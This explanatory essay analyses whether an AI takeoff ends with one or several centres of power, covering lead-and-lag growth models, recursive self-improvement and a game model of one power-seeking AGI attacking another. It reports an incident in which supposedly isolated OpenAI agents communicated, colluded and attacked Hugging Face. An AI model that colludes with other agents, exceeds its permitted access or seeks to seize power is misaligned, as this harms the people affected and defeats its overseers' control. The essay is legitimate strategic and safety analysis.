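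If AIs are homogeneous in alignment, they will probably be nearly all aligned or nearly all misaligned, and much will depend on whether the first one is aligned. They may also cooperate easily. A world with fifty misaligned AIs from fifty developers could then resemble a world with one, and the same fault could appear in all fifty at once.

The main objection is that systems might share the same algorithms but learn from different fine-tuning data, and alignment might depend on the data. Hubinger answers that once a system is general enough to do all the tasks its users want, fine-tuning only points it to the right one. He thinks the system will keep whatever aim it already had, whether that is to do what its users ask or something else. This is his main disagreement with Barnett. If Hubinger is right, a million users could customise their AIs without making the AIs' ultimate goals any more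 diverse.

Another doubt is about when developers would copy one another. While no one knows how to align a powerful AI, they may try many different methods because none has worked. They have much more reason to copy one another after somebody succeeds. This would make homogeneity more likely among aligned AIs than among misaligned ones, which is less worrying than the reverse.

Even AIs that are very similar may not cooperate. Humans have almost the same brains and still fight wars, and small differences in training might lead to large differences in what AIs value. Even exact duplicates can be rivals if their preferences are indexical, meaning that they refer to whoever holds them. For example, if a flaw in training makes every AI want as much computing power as possible for itself, the AIs will be rivals because they share that flaw. Two AIs with completely different designs could be allies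 if they wanted the same future. Similar designs make several AIs more likely to act as one pole, but whether they do depends on whether their goals are compatible.

### Counting by the possibility of conflict

A participant in an online discussion proposed a more direct test, which counts a takeoff as multipolar only if serious conflict or failure of cooperation between the AIs is a significant possibility. The participant argued that people care how many poles there are because they worry about conflict, so the number doesn't matter if the AIs' values and beliefs are so similar that they would never seriously fail to cooperate.

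Another participant preferred to call a takeoff multipolar whenever the agents had significantly different values. Two people who expect the same future can therefore disagree about whether it will be multipolar, because they use different definitions. The person who proposed the conflict test put the chance of a unipolar takeoff between 50% and 90%. This estimate included cases where one AI or family of copies gets far ahead and cases where the leading AIs are too alike to have serious conflicts. The same person agreed that a multipolar takeoff was more likely than not under the other definition.

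The conflict test sensibly counts AIs with the same goals as one pole, but it needs refinement for other cases. Two companies in one country are in conflict every day over customers and staff, so the test has to count only conflict that no higher authority could stop. Two nuclear powers may be very unlikely to fight because each fears the other's weapons. If "possibility" meant "high probability", the test would count them as one pole. It makes more sense to ask whether they would have reason to fight if deterrence failed.

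Conflict may also be quite likely between a dominant power and an enemy with no chance of winning. That world has only one centre of power, however much the weaker side resists. Counting centres of power therefore requires asking who can overrule whom, not just whether conflict is possible.

Calling a world multipolar only when its leading powers might fight would also settle a major dispute by definition. The claim that multipolar worlds risk conflict would be true automatically, because any powers that found a secure peace would count as a single centre of power.

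The conflict test is more useful for deciding whether two actors make their decisions separately. They are two poles if neither can overrule the other and their goals or beliefs differ enough that each might need to resist the other. Two states at peace are therefore still two poles as long as either could end the peace, while two AIs that made a compromise neither could undo would become one. Having two AI poles would not be enough for people who hope to play AIs off against each other, because AIs that might fight each other over some things could still cooperate against people.

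### The agents of July 2026

The different counts can differ widely, as an incident at OpenAI shows. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 of the company's AI agents exchanged messages even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face.

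There was one developer, more than one model, and about 1,200 agents, each with its own test to pass. Some agents took risks with their own tests to help the group, and some wrote of a "collective", which suggests counting them as one centre of power. But they sometimes came into conflict, and Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes David Rein of the research organisation METR calling them "a complex mini-society of AIs". The 700 agents that took part in the attack may be the most useful unit for explaining it, even though that group matches neither a model nor a company.

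None of these groups was a pole, because the agents ran on OpenAI's systems and the company could shut them down. The incident gives some support to the idea that similar AIs can cooperate easily, since the agents came from one developer and were generally inclined to help their peers. But they had little reason to compete, because one agent could pass its test without making another fail. Agents might have behaved very differently if they had all wanted a prize that only one could win.

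## How many developers can end in one centre of power

In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, only the winning team's AI affects the outcome. In practice, the runner-up also finishes, perhaps a few weeks or months later. Many developers can then end in one centre of power only if the leader gains enough power in that interval to overrule all the others. A lead of a few months has rarely been enough to conquer rivals, but it might be if AI improves very quickly and the improvements don't spread to other developers.

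### From months to multiples

Suppose a follower lags the leader by *L* years, meaning that its AI is always as able as the leader's was *L* years earlier. If ability grows exponentially at a rate *g* per year, the leader's ability at time *t* is e^(*gt*) and the follower's is e^(*g*(*t* − *L*)). The ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's is then e^(*gL*), which stays constant as long as the growth rate and the lag do.

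If the follower is three months behind the leader, the gap in ability between their AIs depends on *g*. At *g* = 1, ability doubles about every eight months, so three months is about a third of a doubling, and the leader's AI is 1.28 times as able as the follower's. At *g* = 10, ability doubles every 25 days, so three months is more than three and a half doublings, and the leader's AI is 12.2 times as able.

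The growth rate might also rise as AI takes over more of the work of improving AI. Hyperbolic growth is a simple way to represent this. In it, ability is inversely proportional to the time left before the curve reaches infinity. Real ability can't become infinite, so the curve must stop applying before then, but it may describe growth up to that point. The ratio of the leader's ability to a follower's is then (time left + *L*) / time left, which rises as the time left shrinks, even though the lag *L* stays the same.

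| How ability grows | Follower's lag | Leader's ability divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentially, *g* = 1 | 3 months | 1.28 |
| Exponentially, *g* = 10 | 3 months | 12.2 |
| Exponentially, *g* = 10 | 9 days | 1.28 |
| Hyperbolically, 12 months left | 3 months | 1.25 |
| Hyperbolically, 1 month left | 3 months | 4 |
| Hyperbolically, 1 week left | 3 months | 14 |

The row with a nine-day lag shows that if progress becomes ten times faster and the lag becomes ten times shorter, *gL* is unchanged and the leader is no further ahead than before. Much of the disagreement about small leads is about how the lag changes as progress speeds up.

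*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that once AI automates AI research, any gap between the leader and the others can only grow, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. The ratio of the leader's capability to a follower's does rise if growth is hyperbolic and the follower stays a fixed time behind. But if growth is exponential, however fast, the ratio stays at e^(*gL*), where *g* is the growth rate and *L* is the lag. The ratio may fall if followers can use the leader's discoveries.

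A temporary burst of fast growth would also give the leader only a temporary advantage. Suppose that growth jumps from *g* = 1 to *g* = 10 when AI reaches a certain level of ability, and drops back to *g* = 1 at a much higher level, where researchers run out of easy improvements. The leader enters the burst three months before the follower, and the ratio climbs from 1.28 to 12.2 in that time. It stays there while both are in the burst. When the leader slows down, the follower has three months of fast growth left, during which the ratio falls back to 1.28. The leader would have to use its advantage before then, so the outcome also depends on how long an attack takes and how quickly the follower can defend itself.

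### How much ability is enough

An AI that is twelve times as capable by some measure does not make its owner twelve times as powerful. Even if it writes software twelve times as fast, its owner still has to wait for a factory to make more chips and for an army to be equipped and trained.

In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's 2014 discussion of Bostrom's book, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Even that would give it only a modest share of world output, which was then about $80 trillion a year. With a thousandfold increase, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces.

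A three-month lag would produce a ratio of 10,000 only if *g* were about 37, with ability doubling every week. By this standard, the ratio of 12.2 in the table is far from decisive for a company, although it might be decisive for a country that was already very powerful.

One participant in the discussion thought Christiano's requirement was too strong. A project might only need to control the armies of the northern hemisphere, or it might steal wealth faster than others could create it or prevent its opponents from coordinating. Christiano replied that AI seemed better suited to production than to war, which also requires large investments in people and equipment. He thought governments were much more likely to confiscate a rich firm's assets than the firm was to steal the world's resources without serious repercussions.

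Christiano did see one way for a small company to become dominant suddenly. If AI research went quickly from being a small part of the economy to being most of what mattered, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. The change would have to surprise people, because investors and governments who saw it coming would bid up the price of those resources or acquire their own. He thought clearer communication could make such a surprise much less likely.

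### Private improvement and shared improvement

Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008 was about what happens to the lag. Yudkowsky thought an AI project could improve its own AI with little outside help, and that each improvement would make the next easier, until the project was far ahead of the rest of the world. In that case, followers would get little benefit from the leader's progress. Hanson expected improvement to come from many small innovations in many places, which projects would buy, sell and copy, so followers would benefit a lot from the leader's progress and the leader would also depend on theirs.

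Hanson also described the dispute as one about architecture, meaning the design choices that affect everything a system does. He wrote that in nine years as an AI researcher he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable choices. Most of the work was in getting many details right, which suggests that no single discovery would put one project far ahead.

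Hanson did this research long before modern AI, and at least one later architecture, the transformer, did make a huge difference. Today's language models are based on it. But the Google researchers who introduced it in 2017 published the design, and other companies built their best-known products on it. Hanson may therefore have underestimated how much one innovation can matter, even if he was right that innovations spread.

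Participants in the 2014 discussion looked for reasons AI might not spread in this way. One of them compared a superintelligence to a large island with a lot of internal trade. If a builder becomes 10,000 times better at building houses but builds only his own, the local economy does not grow. Similarly, an AI that uses all its improvements on itself has nothing to sell and gives outsiders little to copy.

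Grace pointed out, however, that before a project produces most of its own improvement, most of that improvement comes from the rest of the world, which must therefore be improving at a similar speed. A project might still leave everyone behind afterwards, but it would have to reach that stage first, and the others would be approaching it at nearly the same pace.

Bostrom looked at past rival projects, including bombs and space projects, and found that the leader was typically ahead by a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched its first satellite less than four months after the Soviet Union.

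If lags in AI are similar, a takeoff that lasts days will probably be over before the second project begins its own. If takeoff lasts decades, several projects will go through most of it together. The outcome is harder to predict if takeoff lasts months or a few years, because the second project may start before the first has finished. Bostrom argues that the first may still gain a decisive advantage if growth is accelerating. The hyperbolic rows in the table show how a follower three months behind can be close to the leader a year before the end but very far behind in the last week.

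Lags in AI may not be similar. A country that wants a bomb has to build reactors and obtain fissile material, but a project that steals an AI might need only a few storage drives. One participant therefore doubted Bostrom's suggestion that a follower would need months to change its approach, arguing that a follower that could watch the leader closely enough to copy its code could run it immediately. Another participant replied that the follower might take a while to accept that its own technology would not win, and that the code might be written for different hardware.

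### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a slow takeoff need not leave several powers, though most people who expect a slow takeoff think it will. For the sake of argument, Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would be able to take over the world if it chose to.

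Kokotajlo began with the claim that, several times in the last 300 years, one state could have conquered the entire world as it had been thirty years earlier. A single warship of the newest type could often have beaten a whole fleet of the previous type. No state did conquer the world, because a few others were always at nearly the same level. But he reasoned that if progress becomes ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years will be worth as much as a thirty-year lead was then, and technology projects sometimes have leads of that length.

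He also needed to explain how a project could keep such a lead. In his simple model, each project discovers innovations and decides whether to publish or hoard them. Everyone can use published innovations, but only the discoverer can use hoarded ones. The project with the largest hoard has the most innovations to work with, even if the other projects together discover many more. A project could therefore pull ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, which some people say it would have to do.

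Hoarding requires secrecy and money, and Kokotajlo thought a project might have enough of both. He did not expect leaks and spying to become ten to a hundred times faster along with the technology, because people would still be working in ordinary companies and governments. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to make a bomb. DeepMind was losing something like a billion dollars a year at the time, and its parent company kept funding it.

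One of his estimates was too high. He imagined a leader whose one-year lead narrows to six months during takeoff, and wrote that those six months would be equivalent to 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. If progress is ten to a hundred times faster, six months is equivalent to 5 to 50 years. The lead would therefore reach his thirty-year standard only if progress were at least sixty times faster.

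Christiano objected to the idea that a project could stay ahead by hoarding its technology. Companies that sell access to their technology can spend the income on more research and computing power, so they should outgrow a project that refuses to sell. Patient investors can support a project like DeepMind for years in today's economy, but if AI made the economy grow very fast, investors who did not share in the growth would soon be poor compared with those who did.

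There are ways around this objection. A company can sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. A government could tax the booming economy and spend the money on a secret project, which would grow with the economy without selling anything. Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, but he doubted that smaller actors such as companies could.

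The distinction matters because the comparison with the Industrial Revolution was about great powers. A country that produces a tenth of the world's output needs to double a little over three times to match today's world output, while a company that produces a hundred-thousandth of it needs to double nearly seventeen times. Kokotajlo answered that a company could gain control of a government through lobbying, activism and some skulduggery, and need not fight it. He usually imagined that the AIs the company had built or bought would already have taken over the company.

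Kokotajlo later found a different problem. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project has 100 ideas its rival lacks. If the rival can find 100 ideas a year, the project is a year ahead. If progress speeds up and the rival can find 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas put the project about five weeks ahead. To stay a year ahead, the project would need to hoard ten times as many ideas.

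He illustrated this with two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the first car stays three seconds ahead. The same happens if each project relies entirely on its own ideas. If 90% of the leading project's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars and providing 90% of the first one's acceleration. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks greatly.

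Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff might be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century. This gave him a strong reason to think a slow takeoff would not produce one dominant project, at least if many projects shared in the progress, although he had started with a reason to think it could.

A reader asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas after all, since that lead can still grow. Kokotajlo agreed that it might. But a project can gain private ideas and still have a smaller advantage if the number of public ideas grows faster. A project with access to 1,000 public ideas and 100 private ones has 10% more ideas than its rivals. If there are later 10,000 public ideas and it has 200 private ones, it has only 2% more. The lead would matter more if a few of the private ideas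 were worth more than all the public ones, as a working design for a new weapon might be.

Kokotajlo did not give up the conclusion entirely. He thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single corporation a decisive advantage. Another reader argued that spying and leaks would not speed up as much as the technology, so hoarding would be easier than in earlier revolutions. Kokotajlo agreed, but was unsure whether this would outweigh the automatic shortening of leads.

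In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said that security experts at major AI laboratories had told him Chinese spies had probably already penetrated their companies, which would make secrecy harder. This is hearsay, and a spy's presence does not mean that the spy can take everything. But if the laboratories' own experts think spies are probably inside, it is risky to assume that any laboratory could keep its ideas secret through a takeoff.

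### Whether AI research is feeding itself

These arguments take the speed of progress as given, but it might increase sharply in an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains why software is the most likely cause in the near term. Developers can put a better AI to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. A leader three months ahead could therefore go through several rounds of software improvement before the follower started, but could not build a chip factory in that time.

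*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing hardware stayed fixed. The two main quantities in its model are the AI's ability, *C*, and algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which is higher when developers need less computing power to train an AI of a given ability. Better algorithms raise the AI's ability, and a more capable AI helps to find better algorithms.

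The strength of each link is an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

(elasticity of new discoveries to *A*) + (elasticity of new discoveries to *C*) × (elasticity of *C* to *A*) > 1.

At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and below 1 it slows. The term before the plus sign represents the effect of past discoveries on new ones, and it is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors because ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of past progress in software, including one by Eth and Davidson for Forethought, reach a similar result. An explosion therefore depends on the rest of the formula, which represents AI's help with the research.

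To compare the condition with data, they measure ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI derives from many tests. They estimate that a 1% increase in research effort yields about a 1% increase in algorithmic efficiency, because both have roughly tripled every year. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. From these figures, they calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive.

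They then estimate how much each point has actually raised productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores sixteen points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold improvement over sixteen points is about 9% a point, compounded. To pass the threshold, AI would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive over the same range.

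Even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineers may still have to wait for experiments to run. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over sixteen points, that is only 2% to 4% a point. But these are averages, and the latest points may have been worth much more than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is probably rising.

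Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a research note published by METR (2026), and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. The comparison still gives some reason to doubt that an explosion was already under way, though 15% is not a precise threshold.

Developers publish other measures of how much AI contributes to their research, and most of these measures are rising quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that edit entire files. Cunningham and colleagues cite two of its figures. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, whereas models from 2025 had only matched them.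 OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

None of these figures can go directly into the formula. Eight times as much code may produce much less than eight times as much progress, and a share that grows a hundredfold may still be small. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, says it is unclear whether developers report the statistics that matter most. He distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks AI can perform, from efficiency, the amount of research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. An AI might be able to do nearly every task but use so much computing power that people remained cheaper for many of them.

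Direct tests of AI research have had less impressive results. The Decoder reports on a METR study of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further percentage point of improvement cost about $2,500 in human work. METR gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would gain about four percentage points. So far, AI agents have made only small contributions to this kind of work.

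Acceleration might also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which training needs two processes and AI speeds up only one of them. If both use the same amount of computing power at first, even reducing one's use to zero only halves the total. Progress would then stall until researchers improved the other process. A leader would pull ahead during the acceleration, then stall near the same limit its followers face while they caught up. AI might also improve mainly at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as mathematics and software, while progress elsewhere remained slow. A developer could then be far ahead in AI research without having much more power over the world.

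### Why a real explosion might still leave leads narrow

Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small gaps in technical skill between developers could become large gaps in power during a self-sustaining acceleration. The formulas show how this could happen. But several developers could go through the acceleration, and their feedback loops might not be independent.

Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to include revenue, which a firm can spend on chips and data that improve its AI further. This supports Christiano's objection, because a developer that hoards its AI gives up revenue it could have used this way. If progress depends heavily on computing power, a hoarder might fall behind even with better algorithms than its rivals. The lost revenue would matter less if progress depends mainly on ideas.

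Whether a developer can keep its lead also depends on data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in training data. A lead based on better data would be hard to keep to the extent that rivals can buy or recreate similar data.

People who expect leads to stay narrow also point to training time. If training a successor takes three to six months, a developer that is three months ahead can complete at most one more generation than its rival, and that generation would have to be an enormous improvement to be decisive. New power stations and data centres take even longer to build. But AI might find ways to improve without a full training run, for example by rewriting the software around a model or by learning continuously as people do. The leader could then improve many times in those three months.

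*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it, partly because a follower can use its competitors' models. This is one reason the lag might shrink during a takeoff. For instance, a follower could benefit from the leader's progress by using the leader's AI for research as soon as it goes on sale. The leader could prevent this by keeping its best AI to itself, but would lose the revenue from sales.

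### What a close race can show

If the leading developers are a few months apart today, that is mainly evidence about the current lag, not about how many centres of power will remain later. Tadepalli cites estimates that the length of the tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, a developer three months ahead has an AI that can complete tasks 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as its rival's can. People who expect one power to win and people who expect several to survive should both expect ratios of about this size before takeoff. They disagree about how the ratio will change after that.

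A close race is still some evidence against a single winner. It makes one developer less likely to reach a critical level of AI years before anyone else. If many developers repeatedly match each new advance within months, that also suggests that the relevant knowledge is spreading or that several groups can find it independently. A close race also counts against the claim that small leads are already compounding. But if the feedback is still too weak to sustain an explosion, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, we would not expect leads to be compounding yet, even if they will later.

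We also may not be able to tell from the pace of progress that the race is about to change. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), improvements start to amplify one another when the feedback from AI outweighs the growing difficulty of research. This can happen before progress visibly speeds up, so a steady trend doesn't rule out an explosion that has just begun. Fast progress doesn't prove that one has begun either, because it can have other causes, such as developers spending much more on hardware.

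Another weakness of public rankings is that they compare only released models. Willison (2026) discusses an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from about $150 in early July 2026 to about $600 by late August. His best guess is that spending jumped when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, they had it for more than a month before its release in early September. A month or so makes little difference at today's pace, but at *g* = 10, an extra five weeks would multiply the leader's advantage by about 2.6, and a developer that expected to win might stop releasing its best models altogether.

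As progress speeds up, the most revealing measure would be how far the follower lags behind the leader in time. If the leading developers' AI began to improve twice as fast and the follower stayed three months behind, the leader would be pulling away. If the lag fell to six weeks, the ratio between their capabilities would be unchanged. To detect a widening gap early, an observer would need to know how capable each developer's internal systems are and how much of its research those systems do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) considers AI's contribution to AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains, and recommends that laboratories monitor it in standard formats. The paper expects competing laboratories to be reluctant to share such figures, and outsiders' estimates to be far less reliable.

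## A model of whether the first AI can shut out the next

Whether the leading developer could take control depends on its lead over the follower, how long its attack would take, and how quickly the follower could secure itself. A two-week lead is plenty if the attack takes three days, but of little use if the attack takes a year and the follower can secure itself within a month. In their draft on the polarity problem, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare these times using what they call the Lag-Attack-Defense model. Every quantity in its basic version is a length of time.

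### One inequality

The AIs in the model are power-seeking AGIs. An attack is any action by one of them that would permanently take away another actor's power unless that actor already had a defence. The definition doesn't specify the kind of action.

Takeoff has a narrower meaning here than it does for Bostrom. It begins when an AGI first exists and ends when the AGI both pursues its goals on its own and can carry out an attack or a defence. An AGI could reach that point well before it became a superintelligence.

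The model has four quantities:

- Takeoff time, *T*, is how long takeoff lasts.
- Lag, *L*, is the time between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time, *A*, is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time, *D*, is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

It also makes eight assumptions:

- The first AI can attack but not defend, and the second can defend but not attack.
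- Each does so as soon as it can.
- Each knows which of them started first.
- There are only two AIs.
- An attack succeeds if the target hasn't finished its defence, and otherwise fails.
- There is only one round of actions.
- Each AI decides without knowing what the other has decided.
- The AIs can't avoid conflict by making a deal.

To see who wins, start the clock when the first AI begins its takeoff. Its attack comes at time *T* + *A*. The second AI starts *L* later, so its defence is ready at *L* + *T* + *D*. The attack comes first if *T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*. Since *T* is on both sides, it cancels, and the outcome is unipolar exactly when

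*A* < *L* + *D*.

The follower therefore has to defend itself in less time than the leader takes to attack, and the difference has to be greater than the lag.

Suppose the follower is 15 days behind the leader and needs 3 more days to set up a defence, so it is safe 18 days after the leader finishes takeoff. An attack that takes 30 days comes too late, and there are several poles. If the attack takes 10 days, there is only one pole. The number of developers and the lag between them are the same in both cases.

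### From durations to probabilities

Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer two ways to work with guesses. The simpler way is to rank the three durations from longest to shortest, which gives six possible orders. The table gives the probabilities they suggest for someone who expects the lag to last months, attack and defence to take days, and defence to take about half as long as attack.

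| Longest to shortest | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 70% | One pole |
| Lag, defence, attack | 20% | One pole |
| Defence, attack, lag | 1% | One pole |
| Defence, lag, attack | 1% | One pole |
| Attack, lag, defence | 4% | Could be either |
| Attack, defence, lag | 4% | Could be either |

If the lag is longer than the attack, the leader wins before the follower has finished takeoff. If defence takes longer than attack, the leader wins even when both start at the same moment. The follower can be safe only if attack takes longest, and even then the leader can win. For example, with an attack time of 30 days, a lag of 20 and a defence time of 15, the follower needs 35 days, so the leader wins. The first four rows leave out such cases, so their sum, 0.92, is a lower bound on the probability of a single pole.

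The belief that the lag will be longer than the attack accounts for 0.91 of that 0.92. Someone who expected followers to be only days behind would get a much smaller bound from the same model.

The other way is to give each duration a normal distribution, with a mean and a standard deviation (SD). Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work out these two cases.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Probability of one pole |
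|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 60, SD 3 | Mean 6, SD 1 | Mean 3, SD 1 | About 1 |
| Mean 15, SD 3 | Mean 30, SD 3 | Mean 3, SD 1 | About 0.003 |

When the mean attack time is 30, *L* + *D* − *A* has a mean of 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 and a standard deviation of the square root of 9 + 1 + 9, or about 4.4. The leader wins only if the total is above zero. Zero is about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the leader's probability of winning is about 0.003.

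These near-certain answers depend on how narrow the distributions are. If we double all three standard deviations in that case and keep the same means, the probability of one pole rises from 0.3% to about 8%. The calculation also treats the durations as independent. They may not be, since an AI that was unusually good at attack might well be good at defence too.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect both the lag and the defence time to be longer than the attack time, and either would be enough to produce a single pole. Their evidence about defence comes from research on computer security, including work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the resources to find one at random. The chance that they find the same flaw is only 1%, so the attacker almost always has a way in. But if both have the resources to find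 all 100, the defender repairs them all, leaving the attacker nothing to exploit. Offence therefore has the advantage when both sides invest little, but defence may have it when both invest a lot. AIs after takeoff might be able to invest a great deal, so evidence from small investments may be a poor guide to them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also cite Rebecca Slayton, who is more sceptical of the attacker's advantage.

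### When an AI would choose to attack

So far, the leader attacks automatically. In a more realistic version, it attacks only if it expects to gain by doing so. Let *W* be the value it places on winning, *F* the value of attacking and failing, and *N* the value of leaving the follower alone. If *p* is its estimate of the chance of success, it attacks when *pW* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*, or equivalently when

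*p* > (*N* − *F*)/(*W* − *F*).

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect *W* to be far higher than *N*, because a surviving rival could interfere with the leader's plans or overtake it and attack. They expect *F* to be a little lower than *N*, because a failed attack wastes resources and might lead to retaliation or an end to trade. If *W*, *N* and *F* are 100, 20 and 10, the leader attacks when it thinks its chance of success is above 11%. If the follower could retaliate severely enough to lower *F* to −100, that threshold rises to 60%. If *F* equals *N*, any chance of success is enough.

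This is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that changing what AIs want and believe may be more practical than changing the durations. A bigger penalty for failure or a smaller prize for success makes attack less attractive. For example, an AI that cared much more about the near future than about later years would have less to gain from sole control, because sharing power might make little difference in the short term.

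The follower's decision seems easier. Losing all its power is so much worse than anything else that it should defend itself even if it probably won't finish in time. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach this result by treating a successful defence as about as good for the follower as never facing an attack. If building a defence would leave it worse off, a follower that is confident of peace may not build one, and a leader that expects this has a new reason to attack. Their model doesn't determine what the two AIs would then do, because it takes each one's beliefs about the other as given. In a Nash equilibrium, each might have to act somewhat unpredictably, in which case a follower that could have protected itself in time would sometimes lose.

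### Free choice of roles

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein next let either AI attack, defend or do something else. The follower can successfully attack a defending leader only if *L* + *A* < *D*, since the lag now works against the attacker. With a lag of 15 days and an attack time of 10, the leader's defence would have to take more than 25 days. The follower also risks having no defence if the leader attacks first. It therefore has good reason to defend.

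Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the leader tends to attack because a failed attack, its worst outcome from attacking, is about as good as its best outcome from defending. In both cases it ends up facing a hostile rival. This is plausible if a failed attack would do the leader little harm, but a leader that expected severe retaliation might prefer to defend.

An AI might also not know whether it is ahead. Suppose it values sole control at 100, surviving alongside its rival at 20, and its own destruction at 0. It expects its rival to attack if ahead and defend if behind. If it is sure that it leads, it attacks however small its chance of success, because even a failed attack leaves it with the 20 it would get by defending. But suppose it thinks it has a 50% chance of being behind. If it attacks when it is behind, its rival attacks first and destroys it. If a leader's attack has a 10%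 chance of success, attacking is worth 14 on average and defending is worth 19, so it defends.

Uncertainty about who leads can therefore discourage attacks, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude, but only if a follower's defence has a good chance of working. If a leader's attack succeeds 30% of the time, attacking is worth 22 and defending only 17, so the AI attacks even though it may be behind. Uncertainty discourages attacks least when the leader has the greatest advantage.

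### What more developers would change

With more than two AIs, the leader has to beat every follower before that follower's defence is ready. Each extra AI adds a condition of the form *A* < *L* + *D*, with its own lag and defence time. The leader may also have to divide its resources among several attacks, which makes each one slower. Every AI also faces more potential attackers, which gives it a reason to defend itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that having more AIs makes a single pole less likely.

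However, not every additional developer helps. If the attack time is fixed and all followers defend equally fast, only the nearest follower matters. Suppose an attack takes 10 days, a defence takes 3, and three followers have lags of 15, 40 and 200 days. Counting from the end of the leader's takeoff, their defences are ready on days 18, 43 and 203, all after the attack finishes on day 10. Adding a hundred developers with lags of a year would not change this, but adding one with a lag of less than 7 days would. If defence times differ, the outcome depends on the smallest sum of lag and defence time, so a well-prepared follower might survive when one slightly closer to the leader does not.

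Distant developers could help protect the leader's nearest follower if their existence slowed the attack. If preparing three attacks at once took the leader 30 days, the nearest follower would be safe by day 18. But the leader could avoid this by attacking one follower at a time, starting with the nearest. At 10 days each, it would finish on days 10, 20 and 30, before any of the three had its defences ready. If two followers were close behind the leader, with defences ready on days 18 and 19, the second attack would come a day too late. Many developers close together therefore protect one another better than the same number spread out.

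Even close followers may add less protection than their number suggests. If five followers each had an independent 20% chance of defending in time, the leader would have only a 33% chance of beating all five. But their chances aren't independent, because they all face the same attacker. If attack turns out much easier than expected, all five will probably fail.

The leader might also defeat only some of the followers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count that outcome as multipolar, whether one rival remains or ten. They note that the model could be used to study how many followers the leader defeats, which would raise the question of how much an AI values a partial victory.

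### Does takeoff speed really cancel out?

Takeoff time disappears from the inequality only because both AIs have the same one. If the leader's takeoff lasts *T*₁ and the follower's *T*₂, the leader wins when

*A* < *L* + *D* + (*T*₂ − *T*₁).

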